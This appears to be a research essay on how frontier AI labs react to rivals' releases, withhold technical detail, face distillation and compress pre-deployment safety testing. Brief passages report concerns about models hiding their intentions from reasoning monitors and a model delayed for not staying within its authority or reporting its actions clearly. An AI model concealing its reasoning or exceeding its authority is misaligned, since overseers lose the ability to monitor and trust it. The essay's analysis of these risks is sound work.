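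OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within 22 days, the New York Times had reported that Google saw generative AI as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* relayed that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved staff from several departments to develop and release AI products, aiming for a conference in May. By January, Google had also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023). The two had stepped back from the company in 2019.

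Google then gave its teams a few months to put generative AI into every major service with more than a billion users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Decoder. The New York Times reported that Google had plans for more than 20 AI products that year.

These reports are good evidence that Google reacted to ChatGPT. They come from inside the company and describe the orders, which changed what people worked on, as a response to ChatGPT. Google would have continued its research on language models anyway, but its executives had been cautious in public about adding new AI features. ChatGPT seems to have changed how many people worked on AI products and how soon Google meant to release them.

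### OpenAI's promise after DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the weights and a research paper, and said it had trained the model for a fraction of what o1 cost. A week later, shares in American technology and energy companies fell, and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on X. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) covered his praise for R1. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) quoted the full post, including "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward.

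Chief executives rarely say in public that a rival's model has changed their company's launch dates. But Altman didn't name the releases or give their original dates. The technology site BGR suspected he meant o3, which OpenAI had unveiled before R1 came out.

The dates suggest that OpenAI barely changed its release schedule. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, and it shipped on schedule on 31 January. Altman may have brought other releases forward, but his post promising to do so was also an easy way to reassure investors on a bad day.

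### OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Goldman (2025) notes in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Pichai had declared a code red at Google three years earlier in response to ChatGPT.

Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also had teams pause work on AGI and the video app Sora 2, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. Keegan thought Altman feared that a weaker ChatGPT would not earn enough to pay for $1.4 trillion of deals. If so, a rival's launch mattered so much partly because OpenAI had already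 made these spending commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. According to 9to5Mac, people familiar with OpenAI's plans had told The Verge that the model would be the company's first response to Gemini 3 and was set to launch on 9 December. The Verge also reported that OpenAI had first planned to launch it later in December but moved the date up because of pressure from competitors, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*.

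OpenAI disputed this. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI had been building the model for "many months". Some customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo.

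The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's evidence makes it very unlikely that the company built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it could still have launched the finished model earlier than planned. If The Verge's sources were right that the launch was planned for "later in December", OpenAI brought it forward by at most 20 days.

OpenAI also seems to have learned little about methods from Gemini 3. Google's researchers said they had improved pretraining, which surprised people who thought it had little room left for improvement. But OpenAI said GPT-5.2 included pretraining improvements too, and it must have made most of them before it saw Gemini 3.

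### Launches on the same day

In early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week. Fortune (2026) called them "dueling releases". On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, one week after Anthropic released its then-latest model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). The two companies launched cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September and launched products on the same day on 7 October.

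Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the AI benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". His description of the pattern is well informed, but it doesn't explain why the releases follow each other. No public document shows that either company chose any of these dates because of the other.

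There is some evidence that Anthropic had already planned its October release, which came on the same day as OpenAI's. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said on 22 September that Haiku 5.5 would arrive "over the coming weeks". Anthropic could still have picked the exact day to compete with OpenAI, but its decision to release the model was not a response to anything OpenAI did that day.

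Chance also produces more shared launch days as companies launch more often. If two companies pick launch days at random from about 260 working days a year, the expected number of shared days is:

shared days = (launches by A × launches by B) / 260

If the companies each made 12 launches a year, they would launch on the same day about once every two years. At 24 launches each, that would happen about twice a year. Doubling both companies' launches makes same-day launches four times as common, even if neither company pays attention to the other.

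OpenAI can also respond quickly without working any faster, because it has several models in development at once. Simo said so when a reporter asked about GPT-5.2's timing, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). A company with two or three nearly finished models can choose which to launch and when.

Competitive pressure doesn't determine every launch, either. A week after the September pair, OpenAI postponed the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model. 梁 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's safety thresholds for staying within its authority and telling users clearly what it had done. The delay came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, when it was bound to attract attention. OpenAI filled the gap with GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched Astra at coding and using computers for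 a fifth of the price, so the delay hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. 梁 also noted that some analysts thought the delay made commercial sense, given how many large companies rely on OpenAI.

### A rumour about a mathematical proof

The best-documented reaction followed a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company's researchers heard the rumour on 1 September 2026 and ran a new internal model on all the problems still open. About 88 hours after they launched the first agents, the system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down.

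The rumour about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was wrong. They had solved a version of a simpler problem about fluids without friction but had not yet published it. Scientific American reported that they were still trying to make a barely readable computer-written proof clear enough for other mathematicians to follow.

OpenAI also said it started when it did because its internal model, in training since 28 August, was performing far better than earlier ones. It might well have tried the model on these problems within a few weeks anyway, so the rumour probably affected when it started more than whether it did.

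OpenAI's admission is credible because it did not help the company. OpenAI published the account during a public dispute over credit, when a company would rather say it had thought of the project by itself. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the dispute as raising doubts about whether researchers can safely use labs' tools for unpublished work. According to Scientific American's summary of Buckmaster's statement, OpenAI was apparently working on the problem before the rumours arrived. If that is correct, the rumours at most made an existing project bigger. But OpenAI did not claim an earlier start, even though doing so would have helped it in the dispute.

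Ding cites the episode as evidence that labs respond to signs of a competitor's progress. It does show this, but the labs were competing over a proof, and OpenAI was already training the model. The speed of the response is more worrying. Google had to move people between departments in 2022, whereas OpenAI could redirect its agents within days, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 of them running at once. If labs can redirect research on AI itself as easily, they will be able to react to each other much faster than they could in 2022.

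This reaction and the one that reportedly produced ChatGPT both happened without a release. In each case, word got out about a result that the people who had it were trying to keep quiet. Labs also seek out information that their rivals keep private. According to Reuters, executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic pressed their banks for insight into the other company's plans to go public.

### Days between releases

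Another kind of evidence is how often labs release models. One series, attributed to the investment firm ARK and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives these median gaps between releases at five US labs:

| Period | Median days between releases |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37.5 |
| 2024 | 13.5 |
| 2025 | 17 |
| Early 2026 | 11 |

The series is hard to trace to an original list of releases, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Even if accurate, they don't show steady acceleration, because the gap shrank mostly between 2023 and 2024 and then grew in 2025.

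Launches would also become more frequent, without any race, if each lab sold more models. Suppose five labs each sell one model and update it every 180 days. If the launches are evenly spaced, one arrives every 36 days. If each lab instead sells a large, a medium and a small model, and updates each every 180 days, a launch arrives every 12 days, although no model is improving any faster.

Smaller updates also shorten the time between launches, even if progress is no faster. A lab that divides a year's progress into six releases instead of two will launch every two months instead of every six.

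Release intervals and counts can be misleading measures of how fast a lab is moving. In 2025, OpenAI took 97 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and 29 to go from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but those version numbers don't measure equal steps. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days in the autumn of 2026, and these would count as three releases even though they belong to one family. OpenAI's launches on 22 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were variants of a flagship model released earlier that month.

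Competition may still explain why labs sell so many models. Nolan described the September launches as part of a price war, with both companies trying to win businesses that had become careful about AI spending. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 matched its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. The companies are racing, but partly to make existing abilities cheaper. Counting releases can't distinguish this from a race to reach dangerous capabilities first.

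The time between equal gains in capability would be a better measure. OpenAI's loss curve comes closer to this, and it becomes much steeper in 2026. But more chips, or AI help with research, could have caused that without any lab reacting to another.

### How to tell a reaction from a coincidence

The most useful evidence would be a launch plan written before the rival's news. If OpenAI's calendar in early November 2025 scheduled GPT-5.2 for 20 December, then Gemini 3 may have led OpenAI to launch it nine days early, on 11 December. If the calendar already listed 11 December, the launch was on schedule and The Verge's sources were wrong. Ding recommends comparing what a competitor did with its existing schedules for computing power and deployment. He would also separate attempts to build stronger models from purely defensive steps, such as wider access to security tools. The need for that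 distinction is one reason he thinks we can't determine from public records whether Anthropic's Mythos warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Internal memos are better evidence of motive than of effect. Altman's code red memo shows that competition worried him, and it changed what staff worked on. But managers also use a rival's success to get support for something they already wanted to do. A memo is much stronger evidence when combined with records of which teams and chips were reassigned, and when.

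A company that moves a launch at short notice may also leave some work unfinished. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users before it had finished adding cybersecurity safeguards to the version for software developers. This could be a sign of hurry, or OpenAI may have planned to widen access in steps. Giving testers less time would be another sign of hurry, though it can have other causes.

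Release dates alone can mislead about which lab was responding to the other. Reuters' sources describe OpenAI responding first, to an Anthropic product that customers couldn't yet see, even though Anthropic released Claude three and a half months after ChatGPT. Labs can also move together for a shared reason, such as a new generation of chips that lets them all finish training at about the same time.

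A statistical test could help if it counted the launches that nobody answered as well as those that somebody did. Suppose a lab launches something every 30 days on average, at random. The chance that it will launch within a week of any given launch by its rival is:

1 − e^(−7/30) ≈ 21%

After 20 launches by the rival, we would therefore expect about four quick follow-ups by chance. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so they would be good evidence that something links the two labs. That link might still be a shared cause rather than one lab reacting to the other. The test would also miss a lab that reacts to rumours before its rival launches.

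### Earlier launches and faster research

The episodes differ in what the rival changed, as well as in the strength of the evidence.

| What came first | What the rival did | Days later | What it changed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word of Anthropic's chatbot, late 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | About 14 | Launch date | Four unnamed people |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google declared a code red | 22 at most | Staff and product plans | Reports from inside Google |
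| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | Altman promised earlier releases | 7 | Launch dates, if anything | Altman's own post |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI declared a code red | 13 | Staff and computing power | Altman's memo |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 | 23 | Launch date, by up to 20 days | Unnamed people; OpenAI denies it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex | Same week | Unknown | None |
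| A rumour about mathematics, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI set agents to work on the problems | Same day | What a new model worked on | OpenAI's own account |

A lab that releases every model two weeks earlier than planned stays two weeks ahead of its original schedule. A lab that does its research 10% faster gets further ahead over time, finishing a year's planned work about a month early and two years' work about two months early. Faster research would leave the whole field less time to solve safety problems, whereas an earlier launch mainly risks shortening the last days of testing.

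Most of these reactions were launches or shifts of staff and computing power towards products. None shows a lab starting a frontier training run early because of a rival's release, though such a decision could stay hidden for months.

An earlier launch can still speed up research indirectly, by showing that there is demand for a product. If Altman had not hurried ChatGPT's release, Google might have declared its code red weeks or months later, and the money that followed might have arrived later too. By the time of Gemini 3, it was widely known that chatbots sold well, so another launch could reveal much less about the market.

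Reacting to a rival can also slow research. When Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, they put aside work on agents and, according to the Wall Street Journal, on AGI. Gemini 3 may therefore have led OpenAI to release one product a few days or weeks earlier while delaying some of the work that people worried about a race most want delayed.

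## Whether withholding technical detail slows rivals

Even when a launch shows rivals that something is worth building, a lab can try to slow them down by withholding technical details, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data before refining it with human feedback. It leaves out the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to both "the competitive landscape" and safety, so readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

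The report does include one result that a rival might have paid for. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted this curve to the small models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is computing power, c is the loss that remains however much is used, and a and b are fitted constants. OpenAI's chart sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, so readers can see that the forecast worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 needed. The accurate forecast made a very expensive training run look like a safer investment, although leading labs already knew by 2023 that loss falls fairly predictably with scale.

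### What labs stopped publishing

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that users would see only a model-written summary of this reasoning, and listed "competitive advantage" among the reasons. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on the reasoning.

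OpenAI also had a safety reason for hiding the model's reasoning from users. It hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model can express its thoughts freely. OpenAI therefore could not train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users unfiltered reasoning.

Google DeepMind's change is less well documented. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. One current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company publishing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers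 introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-4 on it.

According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies. DeepMind did not deny the embargo in that reply, and the scientists' accounts are specific, so the embargo is probably real.

### What the Transparency Index measures

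The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers gather information on each company, score the company, and let it respond before they publish.

| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
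| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The rise and fall partly reflect changes in the method. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the new information in those reports produced much of the improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote many indicators and made some of them stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. It also scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which tied for last place with 14.

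Other findings are harder to explain this way. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Google's fell by only 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

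The total score is also a poor guide to what rivals can learn, because many indicators cover topics such as energy use, working conditions and usage policies. The indicators on basic model information are more relevant, since they include size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, a score of zero in that category. Many large developers now omit the information that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report in 2023.

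### How GPT-3 spread

The best study of how long rivals take to catch up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, for which Ben Cottier traced GPT-3 and eight similar models through public records and consulted about 30 experts. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Researchers outside the large labs waited 23 months for Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate copy about as good as GPT-3, and even then they needed Meta's approval to download it.

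DeepMind built Gopher a year before it published its paper on the model in December 2021. Judging by public announcements, DeepMind took 19 months to catch up, but it actually took seven. Lags based on release dates can therefore make a leader's advantage look larger than it is.

Cottier concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of later models more than anything else did. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they did not know that such models were so useful or that making them larger would bring predictable gains. Other published material, such as code, made little difference to Google and DeepMind but helped Meta and EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers.

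Access to technical details was of modest value to imitators. Cottier estimated that publishing all of a model's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, saves an imitator about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. For OPT-175B, which cost about $6 million in computing, that would be roughly half a million dollars. Copying GPT-3's settings probably saved EleutherAI a month on its own model. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but delayed the better-staffed Meta by only about two weeks.

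In 2022, DeepMind published a finding about how to balance a model's size against its training data, which let developers reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. Withholding that finding would have slowed rivals much more than withholding hyperparameter settings.

Cottier acknowledged that many of these estimates are highly uncertain and come from a few similar cases. All the developers in the study published their architecture and training details, so it offers no comparison with developers that withheld them. Still, the difference between the two groups of imitators is plausible, because withholding technical details does most to slow groups that couldn't work them out themselves, and the leader's closest rivals could.

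### Catch-up lags since labs became more secretive

OpenAI published o1's test scores on 12 September 2024, and 130 days later DeepSeek matched the model with R1. Hiding o1's reasoning didn't stop another company from building a reasoning model. But OpenAI had disclosed the general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought. It had also published charts showing that results improved with more training and more time to think.

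DeepSeek may have had other help. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said after R1's release that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. The 130 days are therefore not a reliable measure of how long it takes to rediscover a hidden method.

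Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far models with downloadable weights lag behind the best models of any kind, using a capability score that combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best downloadable model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

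Epoch's test favors open models. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must instead have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

Epoch also starts counting later than the GPT-3 study does, which makes its lag shorter. Suppose a lab reaches 150 points in mid-August and holds the lead until a rival reaches 154 in mid-November. If an open model then scores 151 the following April, it has taken eight months to match the August model. But the frontier stood at 150 until mid-November, so by Epoch's method the open model is five months behind.

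| What is compared | How the lag is measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Gopher | From GPT-3's paper until DeepMind had a better model | 7 months |
| GPT-3 and OPT-175B | From GPT-3's paper until an equally good copy that many researchers could download | 23 months |
| o1 and R1 | From o1's first scores to R1's release | 4 months |
| Open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI's daily average | 3 months |
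| Open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's daily average | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |

The measured lag also depends on the test. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the longer figures may be more accurate. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

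Open models took almost two years to match the well-documented GPT-3, and they now trail undocumented models by well under a year on all of these measures. If documentation were what followers mainly needed, lags should have grown after 2023. But much else changed over the same period. By 2022, better chips and software had already cut the computing cost of the final training run for a GPT-3-like model from about $12 million to $1.7 million. Secrecy may have slowed followers while cheaper computing, more investment and a larger pool of skilled people sped them up by more.

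However, more recent figures suggest that the gap may have widened. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, and in the forum analysis the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Withheld methods might explain some of the widening, but so might the rising cost of frontier training. A one-month change is also small compared with the differences between tests.

### What staff carry with them and what rivals find alone

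Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed approaches, which papers seldom mention. Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information, followed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reported that, in Zeki's data, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models left for OpenAI and a Nobel laureate left for Anthropic within a day of each other.

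A few people can make a large difference. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million for computing could have copied GPT-3 with around four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. Frontier models now need far larger teams, but the scarce skill is still running a huge training job without wasting it.

Secrecy might even increase this leak. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have made it less attractive to people who care about research, and its staff losses grew over the same period. DeepMind staff gave Fortune several other explanations, including higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. The rules probably weren't the main cause. But a lab gains little from embargoing a paper for six months if the author then leaves for a competitor.

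Rivals also make the same discoveries independently. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it, another developer would have found one or the other within about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind's embargo also lasts six months, so it might gain DeepMind almost nothing when other labs are already close to the same idea.

The leading American labs seem to reach similar capabilities without copying each other's latest models. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 155.9. The companies released them on the same day in February 2026, so neither could have learned from the other's launch. Two weeks later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. The uncertainty in these scores is larger than the differences between them. Earlier papers, shared suppliers and former colleagues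 could all have contributed to the similar scores, and a lab can't undo any of these influences by leaving the architecture out of its next report.

### Learning from a model's answers

A company that can't find out how a model works can still ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the replies. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved more than 28.8 million exchanges.

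The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported almost 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case. That comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, which helps explain why a company can't stop distillation just by blocking its heaviest users.

The US government has made similar accusations. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

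Chinese sources also point to wide use of distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for tightening US limits on chips.

Distillation may still be only one of several reasons for Chinese companies' progress. Millions of exchanges prove that a company made an effort, but not how much its model improved. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model with and without the borrowed answers, which only the developers could do. Anthropic and the US government have reasons to stress copying, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the government wants its chip export limits to work. Chinese developers also produce work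 that others want. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found prominent American companies building products on Chinese open models.

Even so, access to a model probably leaks more than its papers do. Anyone can read a lab's papers for free, yet several companies allegedly ran tens of thousands of false accounts to gain access to the models. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning even though this had disadvantages for users, which also suggests that it thought rivals could learn from that reasoning. Labs may withhold papers first because they lose little by it, whereas they need to sell access to earn money.

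Distillation has limits that a published method doesn't. It helps a weaker model approach a stronger one but helps much less in overtaking it, because the stronger model's answers don't reveal how to build the next model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, also argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If that's right, open models should fall further behind as detection improves.

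Disclosing technical detail affects the race mainly by shortening the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less time to work on safety.

### What safety researchers lose

Secrecy about methods also affects people who aren't trying to build a rival model. Wan and colleagues found that companies run many evaluations on their flagship models but often publish too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a model has seen the questions before, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and a good score on a safety test may be misleading for the same reason.

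The GPT-4 report shows that a lab can disclose a flaw in its testing without helping rivals build a model. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench, a large public set of tests, into the training data, and it excluded BIG-bench from its results. Outsiders could hardly have found this out on their own, and the disclosure helped them see which results to distrust.

Evaluators who read a model's reasoning also need to know whether the lab trained that reasoning to look acceptable, because the model might then learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. A lab could disclose this without publishing the reasoning or the rest of its training method. But if it withholds the raw reasoning, outsiders have to rely on the lab's summary and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the raw reasoning "has disadvantages".

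DeepMind has reportedly withheld more than techniques. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or that described weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper on a competitor's weaknesses might help that competitor fix them, but it would also warn the people who use its models.

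In 2023, OpenAI planned to give further technical details of GPT-4 to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This private access would let evaluators check a lab's methods without helping its competitors. It does less for independent researchers the lab hasn't chosen, who are often the ones who find problems nobody thought to look for.

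## Whether safety testing has become shorter, and why

Private access lets evaluators examine what a lab won't publish, but they usually have to finish before the launch. If competition brings launches forward, testing time is one of the easiest things to cut. Testers and lab staff have complained since 2024 that labs are cutting it. Published dates support some of these complaints but don't show a steady decline in testing time.

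### Published evaluation windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects what system cards and evaluators' reports disclose about testing time. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain mistakes. However, it agrees with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (2025), METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the GPT-5.5 report from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk.

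The table adds two later models. The last column counts weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Released | Who tested it | Window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
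| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 or 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | June and July 2026 | Four private red teams | 23 days before a limited preview, 36 before general release | 17 or 26 |
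| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | No access before release | 0 |

Two documents from 2025 suggest how long testing should take. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", as miclchen quotes it. AEF-1 is less demanding, since a minor update to a familiar model might not count as substantially novel.

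Most of the windows in the table are less than half that long. Among tests of what a model can do, GPT-5's came closest to that length. METR received access on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the launch, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether METR kept access until release. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) likewise puts the longest continuous outside access to GPT-5 at between two and three weeks.

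GPT-5.6 met the 20-day standard if its general release counts, but not if its limited preview does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations began looking for ways around the model's safeguards on 3 June. OpenAI gave a small group of partners a limited preview on 26 June, 17 weekdays later, and released the model generally on 9 July, 26 weekdays after that testing began. The US government had asked for the limited preview, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), so some of the extra testing time before general release may have come from that request rather than from OpenAI's own schedule.

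The table mixes evaluators, so following one evaluator at one lab is a safer way to look for a trend. METR's windows at OpenAI grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited the greater access to GPT-5 and better methods for "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". At Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute went from less than a week to eight days, then to three working days, then to no early access. The American government's testing centre had a week with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's windows did not all shrink together.

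Earlier testing windows were often no better. The 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since then. Six days with o1-preview was an improvement on that.

### What a window leaves out

Many testing windows are not public. The GPT-5.6 card describes tests by METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute but gives no dates for them. The windows that are public may not be typical, and the bias could go either way. Labs have a reason to publish long windows, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones as a caveat on their results.

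Evaluators also don't always test the model that the lab releases. OpenAI gave METR an earlier version of GPT-4.5. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received one version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second version was final, but warned METR the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Except where it was clearly describing the early version, METR used only results it collected after the warning, so although it had access for two weeks, it had about two days to collect the main results for the draft.

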